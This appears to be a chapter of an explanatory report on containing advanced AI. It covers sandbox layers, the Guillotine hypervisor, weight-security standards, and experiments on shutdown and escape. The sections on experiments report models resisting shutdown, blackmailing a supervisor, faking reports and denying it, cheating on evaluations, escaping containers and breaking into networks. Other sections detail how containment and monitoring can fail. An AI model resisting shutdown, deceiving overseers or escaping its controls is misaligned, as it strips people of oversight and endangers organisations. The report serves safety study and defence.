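An AI under test may tamper with the test, which Lampson's program had no reason to do. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* for future builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. They imagine a system that learns to get high scores in a video game. It discovers that exploiting bugs in the game earns more points than playing well, and that exploiting bugs in the software around the game earns even more. It ends up running its own code on the server, although its only goal was ever the score. Developers would want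 to test such a system before trusting it, but the tests that reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

Babcock and his co-authors set six requirements for a container:

- It blocks every unintended way in or out, including data that one test leaves behind for the next.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that developers see the computation that took place and not a version the AI prepared for them.
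- It supports reliable tripwires, which the AI can neither remove nor study in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same behavior and developers can study a fault again.
- It allows a secure reset of the hardware after each test.
- It keeps simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another.

Only the first and last of these six requirements are about confinement in Lampson's sense. The other four protect the test evidence that a capability gate depends on. No software available in 2016 met all six, but Babcock and colleagues believed developers could build a container that did by combining existing techniques with a few new components.

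Babcock and colleagues also sorted containers by the burden they put on developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. Medium containment causes noticeable delays or loss of performance, and heavy containment severely limits what the AI can be used for. Most earlier work had dealt with heavy containment, such as allowing the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues expected competitive projects to refuse heavy containment, so they concentrated on measures that developers might accept.

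A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the same three researchers, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), described how people defeat their own safeguards. If a container doesn't work with the tools that researchers use, somebody will eventually break a security feature to get their work done. If a tripwire gives too many false alarms, developers may start to ignore it or turn it off. The guidelines also recommend keeping sensitive information, such as books on psychology or computer security, away from the AI. This advice conflicts with efforts to make AI safe by teaching it what people value, because the information that helps it learn their values can also help it manipulate them.

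### The layers from the inside out

The innermost layer encloses a single running program, or process. Before any risky code starts, the operating system records which files and functions the process may use, then blocks all other requests. This adds little overhead and stops most accidental damage. But the process still relies on the operating system's core, so a flaw there can expose the whole machine. Machine-learning software adds to the risk because many of its libraries are written in languages where memory errors are easy to make and sometimes exploitable.

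A virtual machine gives the program an entire simulated computer with its own operating system. If the program takes over that operating system, it is still inside the simulation. Containment then depends on the hypervisor, the software that creates and separates virtual machines. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They were also unsure how to handle graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI, because GPU drivers are complicated and need privileged access to the hardware. An emulator, which carries out each machine instruction in software, isolates the program more thoroughly. Malware analysts use emulators, but emulation is far too slow for training a large model.

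Restricted hardware moves some of the protection into the chips. An AI chip can be designed to run only code with an approved digital signature, block its host computer from accessing its memory, and encrypt what it sends to other chips. Then an attacker who controls the host's operating system still can't read the weights. Today's products provide only part of this protection, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable spy agencies. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a secure area of the host's processor, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Current chips also don't stop someone from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

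A firewall or gateway at the network boundary allows traffic only to approved destinations, but each of those destinations remains a possible route out. Incoming data is also a danger, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document or corrupt training data. Under the draft standard, all outside data therefore goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

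An air gap removes the outside connection, so an AI cannot reach the internet directly. It does not protect the test results, the monitoring system or the hardware, which is why Babcock and colleagues considered it insufficient. Staff may also create unplanned connections to get around a technical problem. In the draft standard, the isolated network can join several buildings over encrypted links, each passing through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The network is cut off from the internet, but it still has cables that an attacker could try to reach.

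The outermost layer is the building, for which the draft borrows from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. These rooms have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material inside is stored. Such a building keeps out intruders and eavesdroppers, but an authorized employee inside can still make a mistake or follow a bad suggestion from the AI.

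### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives the most detailed design for the middle layers. It addresses a weakness of ordinary hypervisors, which run on the same processors as the programs they supervise. Because the two share memory caches and other circuits, a program can sometimes infer what the hypervisor is doing from the traces it leaves there. Guillotine runs the AI and the hypervisor on separate sets of processor cores, each with its own memory, and no wires connect the AI's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

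The hypervisor's cores can pause the AI's cores, read or change their memory, step through the computation one instruction at a time, or cut the power. To guard against self-improvement, they can also lock the AI's memory so that the AI can't add or rewrite executable code while running. When the AI wants to use a device, it writes a request into a small shared area of memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor examines the request, operates the device itself and writes back the result. This applies even to GPUs, so the hypervisor can record or block all inputs and outputs.

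A separate program, the misbehavior detector, uses those records to decide whether the AI has become dangerous. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box, so the design doesn't settle what counts as misbehavior. It does specify what happens once the detector or the administrators raise the alarm, with six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI | What it takes to restore service |
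|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its approved channels | Nothing |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts the channels or records more | A vote |
| Severed | It loses all channels, but its chips stay on for examination | A vote |
| Offline | All its chips lose power, and machinery disconnects the cables | A vote and reconnection |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables | A vote and new cables |
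| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation | A new installation |

Seven administrators vote on changes to the AI's isolation. Relaxing it takes five votes, while tightening it takes only three. If the AI wins over four administrators, it still can't loosen its confinement, and the other three can still tighten it. If each administrator has a 20 percent chance of giving in to the AI, and they give in independently, it gets the five votes it needs about one time in 200, compared with one time in five if a single administrator were in charge. The low threshold for tightening also lets three mistaken or malicious administrators order the destruction of the data center.

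A Guillotine system goes offline if its hypervisor detects an error in itself, or if either the hypervisor or the administrators' console stops receiving the regular signals they exchange. Before loading a model, the console checks that the hardware and software are genuine. On the network, the system identifies itself as the host of a potentially dangerous AI, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that their AIs can't work together to improve themselves.

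A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, compares Guillotine to the containment structure of a nuclear power plant and describes it as air-gapped, but at the standard level the AI may still use the network through the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues also want governments to require such systems for the riskiest models, with inspectors visiting to check that the destructive switches still work. Companies that complied would face less legal liability if their AI still caused harm.

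Guillotine's main gap for an AI in development is that it is designed to run finished models. Training spreads a model over thousands of chips and continually changes its weights, and the paper does not explain how the hypervisor would supervise training. An agent that writes and runs software would also need a second container for its programs, since Guillotine forbids new code on the AI's own cores.

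### Four levels of defense

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) takes the nuclear comparison further. A typical commercial reactor uses fuel too dilute to explode like a bomb. If the reaction speeds up, detectors release rods that absorb neutrons. Backup systems can cool a damaged reactor, and a concrete building and an exclusion zone limit the harm if everything else fails. Turchin proposes four corresponding levels of protection for AI and collects more than 50 ideas for them. The first level is a safe design. The second limits the system's abilities and shuts it down at the first sign of rebellion. The third is the box, and the fourth is a set of ways to stop an AI that has escaped, such as starting a second AI to oppose it.

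Turchin puts most of his hope in the second level. The title refers to Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has been cooperating turns against its owners. Turchin argues that an AI cannot conceal the idea of hiding its plans until it has had the idea, so a monitor might briefly be able to read it. The window could be as short as a millisecond, and he accepted that the neural networks of the time had no readable stream of thought. Many current models do write out their reasoning, but Mickens and colleagues note that this text may not match the computation behind the model's answer.

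By contrast, Turchin gives the box only about a 10 percent chance of stopping a malevolent AI, because an AI that is looking for a way out of the box has already got past the first two levels. He therefore recommends using the most capable systems as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90 percent over 1,000 uses and 37 percent over 10,000. Rare use may suit an oracle that answers a few major scientific questions, but an agent writing software can call its model thousands of times in a day.

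### Whether the layers fail together

The case for many layers, including Turchin's four, rests on multiplying their chances of failure. Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 will fail together once in a million. Now suppose that all three also depend on one piece of software, and that a flaw in it opens all of them once in 1,000. The total chance of failure is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

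or about one in 1,000. The shared flaw makes the container a thousand times less reliable than the multiplication suggested. Adding a fourth layer that relies on the same software would hardly help, since almost all of the remaining risk comes from the flaw.

An intelligent opponent can itself be the shared cause of failure across several safeguards. Turchin records that Yudkowsky objected to multiplying small probabilities because an agent capable enough to get through one stage may be capable enough to get through them all. Unlike neutrons in a reactor, an AI could look for a way around its controls, which limits how much reassurance the nuclear record can give.

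Designers can reduce the problem by making the layers as different as possible. Babcock and colleagues advised combining methods from separate categories, such as an air gap and a virtual machine, rather than using two virtual machines. The two encryption devices in the draft SL5 standard come from different suppliers for the same reason. Conitzer's safety valve also needs different layers, because its outer container must hold an AI that has just left the inner one.

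Detecting escape attempts matters as much as blocking them. Suppose again that each attempt on a layer succeeds once in 100. An AI that has unlimited attempts and keeps its progress will need about 300 attempts on average to get through three layers. If every failure sends it back to the start, it will need about a million. Babcock and colleagues recommended intrusion detection partly for this reason, and the first alarm should also alert people who can shut the system down.

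Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, criticize designs in which each safeguard works in isolation. They argue that such safeguards don't share information and leave unmonitored gaps between them. They argue by analogy with antivirus software and test no container, but the criticism is reasonable. It is also in tension with the advice to keep layers independent. A sensible compromise is to build the layers from different components and connect their alarms, although all the layers then share an alarm system.

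### Who and what may reach the system

Even a well-built container has people who can open it and tools that connect it to other systems. The draft SL5 standard divides staff into five levels of sensitivity. At the lowest level, the company runs basic background checks. At the highest, it interviews the candidate and verified references, and closely monitors the person's work on sensitive systems. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

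Two authorized people must also approve each important operation on the weights. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. A two-person rule makes theft and bribery harder, but it can delay an emergency response. The American government's catalog of security controls, on which the draft builds, warns organizations to consider this risk. Guillotine's voting rule deals with the risk of delay by making it easier to stop the system than to release it.

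Designers limit the AI's own access by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that has to look up customer orders might get permission to read one database, but not to change it or open any other. In Guillotine, each permission covers one particular device. Designers can also give the agent short-lived credentials, digital keys that expire after some minutes or hours, so a stolen or copied key soon becomes useless. The agent can still do damage before its key expires, and the time limit fails if the agent can reach the server that issues new keys. Turchin suggests putting a time limit on the whole system, with a power supply that shuts off unless a person confirms every hour that it should stay on.

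Some designs also limit conversation. Babcock and colleagues concluded in 2016 that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations with people, and that beyond a still higher level, even its log files need careful handling. Turchin proposes concealing the operators' personal details, delaying messages in both directions, and having someone else watch the operators. The strictest proposals permit only a few yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, which is enough to choose between designs but not to make a persuasive case. Companies that sell chatbots could apply such limits only to models they are still testing.

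### Protecting the weights

Separate rules apply to the weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, studied this problem, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so an attacker who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. RAND also considered weights easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer could memorize.

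According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by one co-author's company, Irregular, the study describes 38 ways to attack the weights. It also defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops only amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop organized criminals or insiders, and level 5 is meant to protect the priority targets of a national cyber operation. The speaker added that some researchers still kept weights on laptops. This falls short of even level 2, which allows weights only on servers, according to Mickens and colleagues. From level 4 upward, the model must run inside hardware that shields it from the rest of the computer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports RAND's finding that companies might be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

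The draft SL5 standard is an attempt to specify level 5. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights stay in small enclaves within the isolated network, where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may program interactively. AI-written experiments run on confined machines outside the enclaves, which keeps the weights apart from an agent's commands.

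The last defense is a hardware limit on egress, the data leaving an enclave. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte weight file would take 100 days, even if nobody detected the theft and the thief used the entire allowance. Without a limit, it could take only hours. The limit still leaves ample room for legitimate use, since 10 gigabytes can hold more than a billion words of plain text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

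The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. A compressed 50-gigabyte version of the model could be copied out in five days. The limit also makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because they would have to exchange large updates, perhaps on encrypted disks carried between them.

An egress limit does not stop a short harmful message. A one-kilobyte instruction, about 170 words, uses one ten-millionth of the daily allowance and passes at once. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that somebody can also reveal some of the methods behind an AI system in a brief conversation. Developers therefore need to check the content of outputs as well as the amount, which brings back the problem of recognizing harm.

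### From design to construction

Engineers already use most of the individual parts. Process sandboxes, virtual machines, air gaps and guarded rooms are all common, and researchers have mathematically verified small hypervisors. Companies sell cryptographic devices that require several people to approve an action. After the escapes of July 2026, OpenAI built an offline training environment. The protective features of AI chips exist in part.

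Most of the complete systems have been designed but not built. Mickens and colleagues describe Guillotine as a research direction and report no prototype or measurement of how much it would slow a model. Turchin's design deliberately ignores the cost of implementation. The SL5 standard is a first draft that covers only the measures companies would have to start years ahead, and it aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft is mainly a defense against spies. It counts a misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes work on SL5 as research and prototyping, and reports that another group is developing highly secure computing clusters.

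### Whether physical limits can hold a superintelligence

All these designs rely on components that a much more intelligent system might defeat. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize a more hopeful RAND report. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do more computing than its hardware allows, recover information that isn't there, or move objects without physical means, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits.

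In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI named AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan gains abilities, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. In the end they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. A one-time pad is secure against unlimited intelligence because every message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text. If AIvan intercepts four scrambled letters, one key turns them into "stop" and another into "wait", and nothing in the letters shows which key Alice used.

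The people who control access are weak points, because an AI could try to persuade them to help it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail or expose the AI, and that it is harder when several people must act together. They claim that good safeguards could deny an AI some actions, delay others and make its attempts easier to detect, though they don't promise perfect containment.

Critics doubt that real systems come close to these ideals. Human attackers have already crossed air gaps and tricked people into giving up secret keys. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they saw no reason to think any existing sandbox could, or ever would, withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. Turchin expects his four levels to help against an AI of about human ability but not against a superintelligence, so he would use them to prevent a superintelligence from arising. Requiring several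 people to agree also gives less protection if a single argument can persuade them all.

Both sides can be right, because the RAND argument is strongest for protecting keys, weights and off switches, and weakest for the channel through which the AI does its work. Cryptography can keep a message secret from an AI, and a disconnected cable carries no data however capable the AI is. Alice and Bob want nothing from AIvan, but developers want answers, software and scientific results from the AI they are containing, and the laws of physics don't guarantee that those outputs are safe to use.

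## Experiments on shutdown, escape and persuasion

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gave language models a list of math problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. To comply, the model only had to carry on and let the script run. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the team counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered further problems.

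The experiment covered thirteen models and, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 100,000 trials. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when their instructions didn't ask them to allow it. When the user asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2 percent when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

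Moving the request to allow shutdown into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. Developers put their standing instructions in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank anything a user types. *The Law of Stop* puts the highest resistance rate at 97 percent and concludes that an instruction, however firm, is "only another consideration the model weighs".

### Why the models resisted

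With so many trials, chance explains very little of these differences, but their cause is disputed. The models may have a drive to survive, or they may have learned to remove obstacles to finishing a task because training rewards finished tasks. Or they may have been confused by orders both to solve the problems and to let a script stop them.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether confusion explained the resistance by telling three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that the developers were shutting them down to wipe them and install a more capable system. A survival drive should have increased resistance in that case, so the result counts against such a drive in those three models. Confusion explains much of Palisade's data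 too, but Grok 4 still resisted in two trials out of three when told clearly which order came first. A strong tendency to finish the task fits that case better than confusion does.

The cause of a failed shutdown matters for choosing a remedy, since clearer wording helps with confusion but might do nothing about a survival drive. The cause matters less at the moment of shutdown, because a model that ignores the order only to finish its math is still running. At a failure rate of 2 percent, an order to stop 1,000 agents would leave about 20 running.

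Thorstad doubts that the study provides much evidence about catastrophe, because nothing harmful depended on the math problems, it was one study of one task, and after clear instructions the resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. He is right about the scope. His point about the single model is weaker, because all three of the most capable models resisted when nobody had told them not to, and developers can't count on always remembering to include that instruction. The models are also old by now. OpenAI alone has since released several generations, and GPT-5's resistance rates, whether high or low, don't necessarily apply to them.

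A study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, centered its scenario on a threat to the model. Claude 4 could infer from fictional company emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Across leading models, the blackmail rate was 79 to 96 percent, according to *The Law of Stop*. In a deliberately extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the supervisor's life. Researchers have also built a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that threaten a model's survival. In a companion case study, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when confronted.

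These rates describe how often models acted a certain way in one invented story, and the Anthropic story gave the model both a motive and a means. The models may also have recognized that the story was invented. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an experiment with an agent in a sandbox on AISI's own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the emails as fiction and play the villain, so the published rates could be too low or too high.

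Later studies have tried other designs. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests seven models by sending agents shutdown requests while they work on tasks from three software engineering datasets. These tasks are much closer to agents' usual work than a list of math problems. Some of the requests are forged, and an agent should ignore these, because one that stops for anybody lets attackers shut it down. But the study measures only what an agent does once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The agents' goals also come from their prompts, so the design can't show how a model would pursue a goal learned in training.

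Some experiments leave out the task. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), research from 2023 found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased their stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 paper has a very small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios, and warns that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive to survive. It also cites work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve a different model, behavior that a drive for self-preservation would not directly explain.

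Palisade deliberately put its shutdown script where the models could interfere with it. A developer's real off switch should be outside the container, so that an agent that resists shutdown would have to escape before it could tamper with the switch.

### Escaping from a container

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can escape from containers, a common, lightweight kind of sandbox that shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on. The team, from AISI and the University of Oxford, built 18 containers and put a known weakness in each, ranging from careless settings to flaws in the underlying software. They rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, with levels 1 and 2 taking less than half an hour. A model succeeded if it read a secret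 string stored outside the container. The team ran each container inside a virtual machine to keep any model that escaped from getting further.

Each model made five attempts at each task. The older models could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the newer ones 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Attempts that ended in escape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
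| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

The last four percentages follow from the number of failures that Marchand and colleagues counted for each model, assuming 90 attempts apiece.

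In the original tests, the large models usually escaped at difficulty levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40 percent of attempts at level 3, and no model escaped at level 4 or 5. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its 14 failures reveal little about its limits, because in each one the model had crashed its own container while attacking it. The researchers still counted a crash as a failure, since in real use it would end the agent's run and attract attention.

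Part of the jump in success rates comes from the token budget, which was 40 times larger for the newer models. In the original tests, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. If a developer sees no escapes in a cheap test, the model might still escape in a longer run.

The scores also mix ability with willingness. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, but it stopped working before its budget ran out in 92 percent of its failures, and nearly half of its attempts contained language typical of a refusal. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Telling the models what the weakness was roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but left GPT-5's about the same.

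The benchmark measures escape from containers with known faults, under conditions that favor the attacker. Nobody was watching for break-ins, and the virtual machine around the container was not a target. The results therefore can't show that a well-built, up-to-date container would fail. But builders can easily overlook weaknesses. During the benchmark's development, models escaped in four ways that the team hadn't planned and then had to close. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advised against relying on lightweight containers alone, and recommends at least a virtual machine with a container inside it.

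The models also knew that escape was the goal. Unless a model was hiding its ability, this makes it less important whether they believed the situation was real. But the test doesn't show whether they would try to escape without being asked. AISI published some evidence on this in September 2026. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Those simulations were built to look for such attacks, but some agents have escaped in 2026 during tests that had nothing to do with escaping.

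### Breaking into a defended network

An agent that escapes its container will usually be on a company network. AISI tests how well models can attack such networks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to break into one machine after another. Its earlier ranges were easy targets, with weaknesses planted in sequence. AISI acknowledged that they also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

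In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that consists of a 32-step attack on a small company. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and, according to a later AISI post, was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

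AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network for a fictional research company with strong security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research systems, without human help, in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

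Twelve successes in twelve runs don't establish a 100 percent success rate, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. Even a 78 percent success rate would be very bad for the defense. The successful runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

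The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, one standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small and had no real users. However, AISI noted that the models could have done better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide.

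The most important limitation for containment is the lack of defenders. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, and a security team might have cut the connection in the first hour, but the test can't show whether it would have. The results show that passwords, restricted accounts and encrypted traffic are not enough for the outer layer of a container without defenders. Zero Energy did not test an air gap or a hardware limit on outgoing data, which work differently.

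Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement between model generations. On challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. On another set of tests, which require a model to carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

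High scores in such tests can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal by a shortcut that the testers never meant to allow, its score may overstate its skill at the intended task. The shortcut is still a concern for someone designing a container. The imaginary game-player that Babcock and colleagues used to explain the containment problem also began by exploiting bugs to raise its score.

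### The gatekeeper

None of these tests let the AI escape by persuading people. Marchand and colleagues ruled out persuading the people who ran the evaluation, and a simulated network contains no people to persuade. Yudkowsky's AI-box game tests only persuasion. One player takes the part of an AI in a sealed computer, the other plays the gatekeeper who can release it, and they exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

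The rules, summarized in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, forbid real bribes and threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count. The gatekeeper must also keep talking for the full two hours, and the AI cannot lose before that time is up.

Yudkowsky played the AI in two games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He would have owed them $10 and $20 if they had kept him in, but both let him out. People then offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out, and he played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two. He explained why he stopped in a passage that the wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes: "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." Other people have played since. One of them, Tuxedage, who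 wrote *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote a modified set.

Three wins in five games are consistent with a chance of winning anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The players were volunteers interested in the subject, and the early games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Secrecy is the biggest problem because the players may publish only the result unless both consent to more, so nobody else can check whether the winning argument would work on a real guard or only on someone playing a game. Giving in cost the first two gatekeepers only the $10 or $20 they would have won. The later three had much more money at stake, but the rules still required them to stay in a conversation that a real guard could end.

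Other differences make the game too easy for the gatekeeper. A human played the AI, and the gatekeeper had to hold out for only two hours, while a real guard might have to hold out for years. A single honest win by the AI player is enough to refute the claim that nobody could ever talk a determined person into opening the box, but the game can't be used to estimate how often a guard would fail.

### Debaters, donors and guards

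There is much better data on how well AI persuades ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

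The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than random members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After this training, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

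The advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and across all groups the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. Accuracy hardly mattered, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up, which is worrying for anyone who has to judge an AI's arguments for more access.

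In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The donors were in a very different position from a trained guard. They were giving pennies to a good cause, and nobody had instructed them to refuse. A guard knows that the AI might try to manipulate people, risks losing a job by giving in, and under a two-person rule can't release anything alone. An average shift of several points also doesn't mean that one person in ten or twenty will break a serious rule. And because the AI systems were instructed to persuade, the experiments don't show whether a model would try to influence the people overseeing it for its own reasons.

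Some differences, however, could make persuasion easier in a workplace than in the experiments. The median policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, but an employee might work with the same model every day for months. An AI that talks to hundreds of employees needs to find only a few who are receptive. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect employees much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

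The experiments support one of the design proposals. Turchin suggested delaying messages between an AI and its operators. In the experiments, limiting the speed and length of the AI's messages removed its lead over the best human persuaders. The AI could still do harm, because it then matched coached debaters, who had moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Fading doesn't help if a guard can open the container during the conversation. It might help if the rules required a wait between the request and the decision, but these follow-ups came too late to show whether a day or a week would be enough. A more direct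 test would be to hire people as guards, pay them for refusing, and give the AI weeks to persuade them.

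## Escapes from test environments in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to escape, and they didn't need to persuade a person to let them out. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent attacks a program on another machine and brings back a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI took more than eleven days to notice. Its disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and Anthropic found that models had broken into real organizations without anyone at the company knowing.

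### A container with one service open

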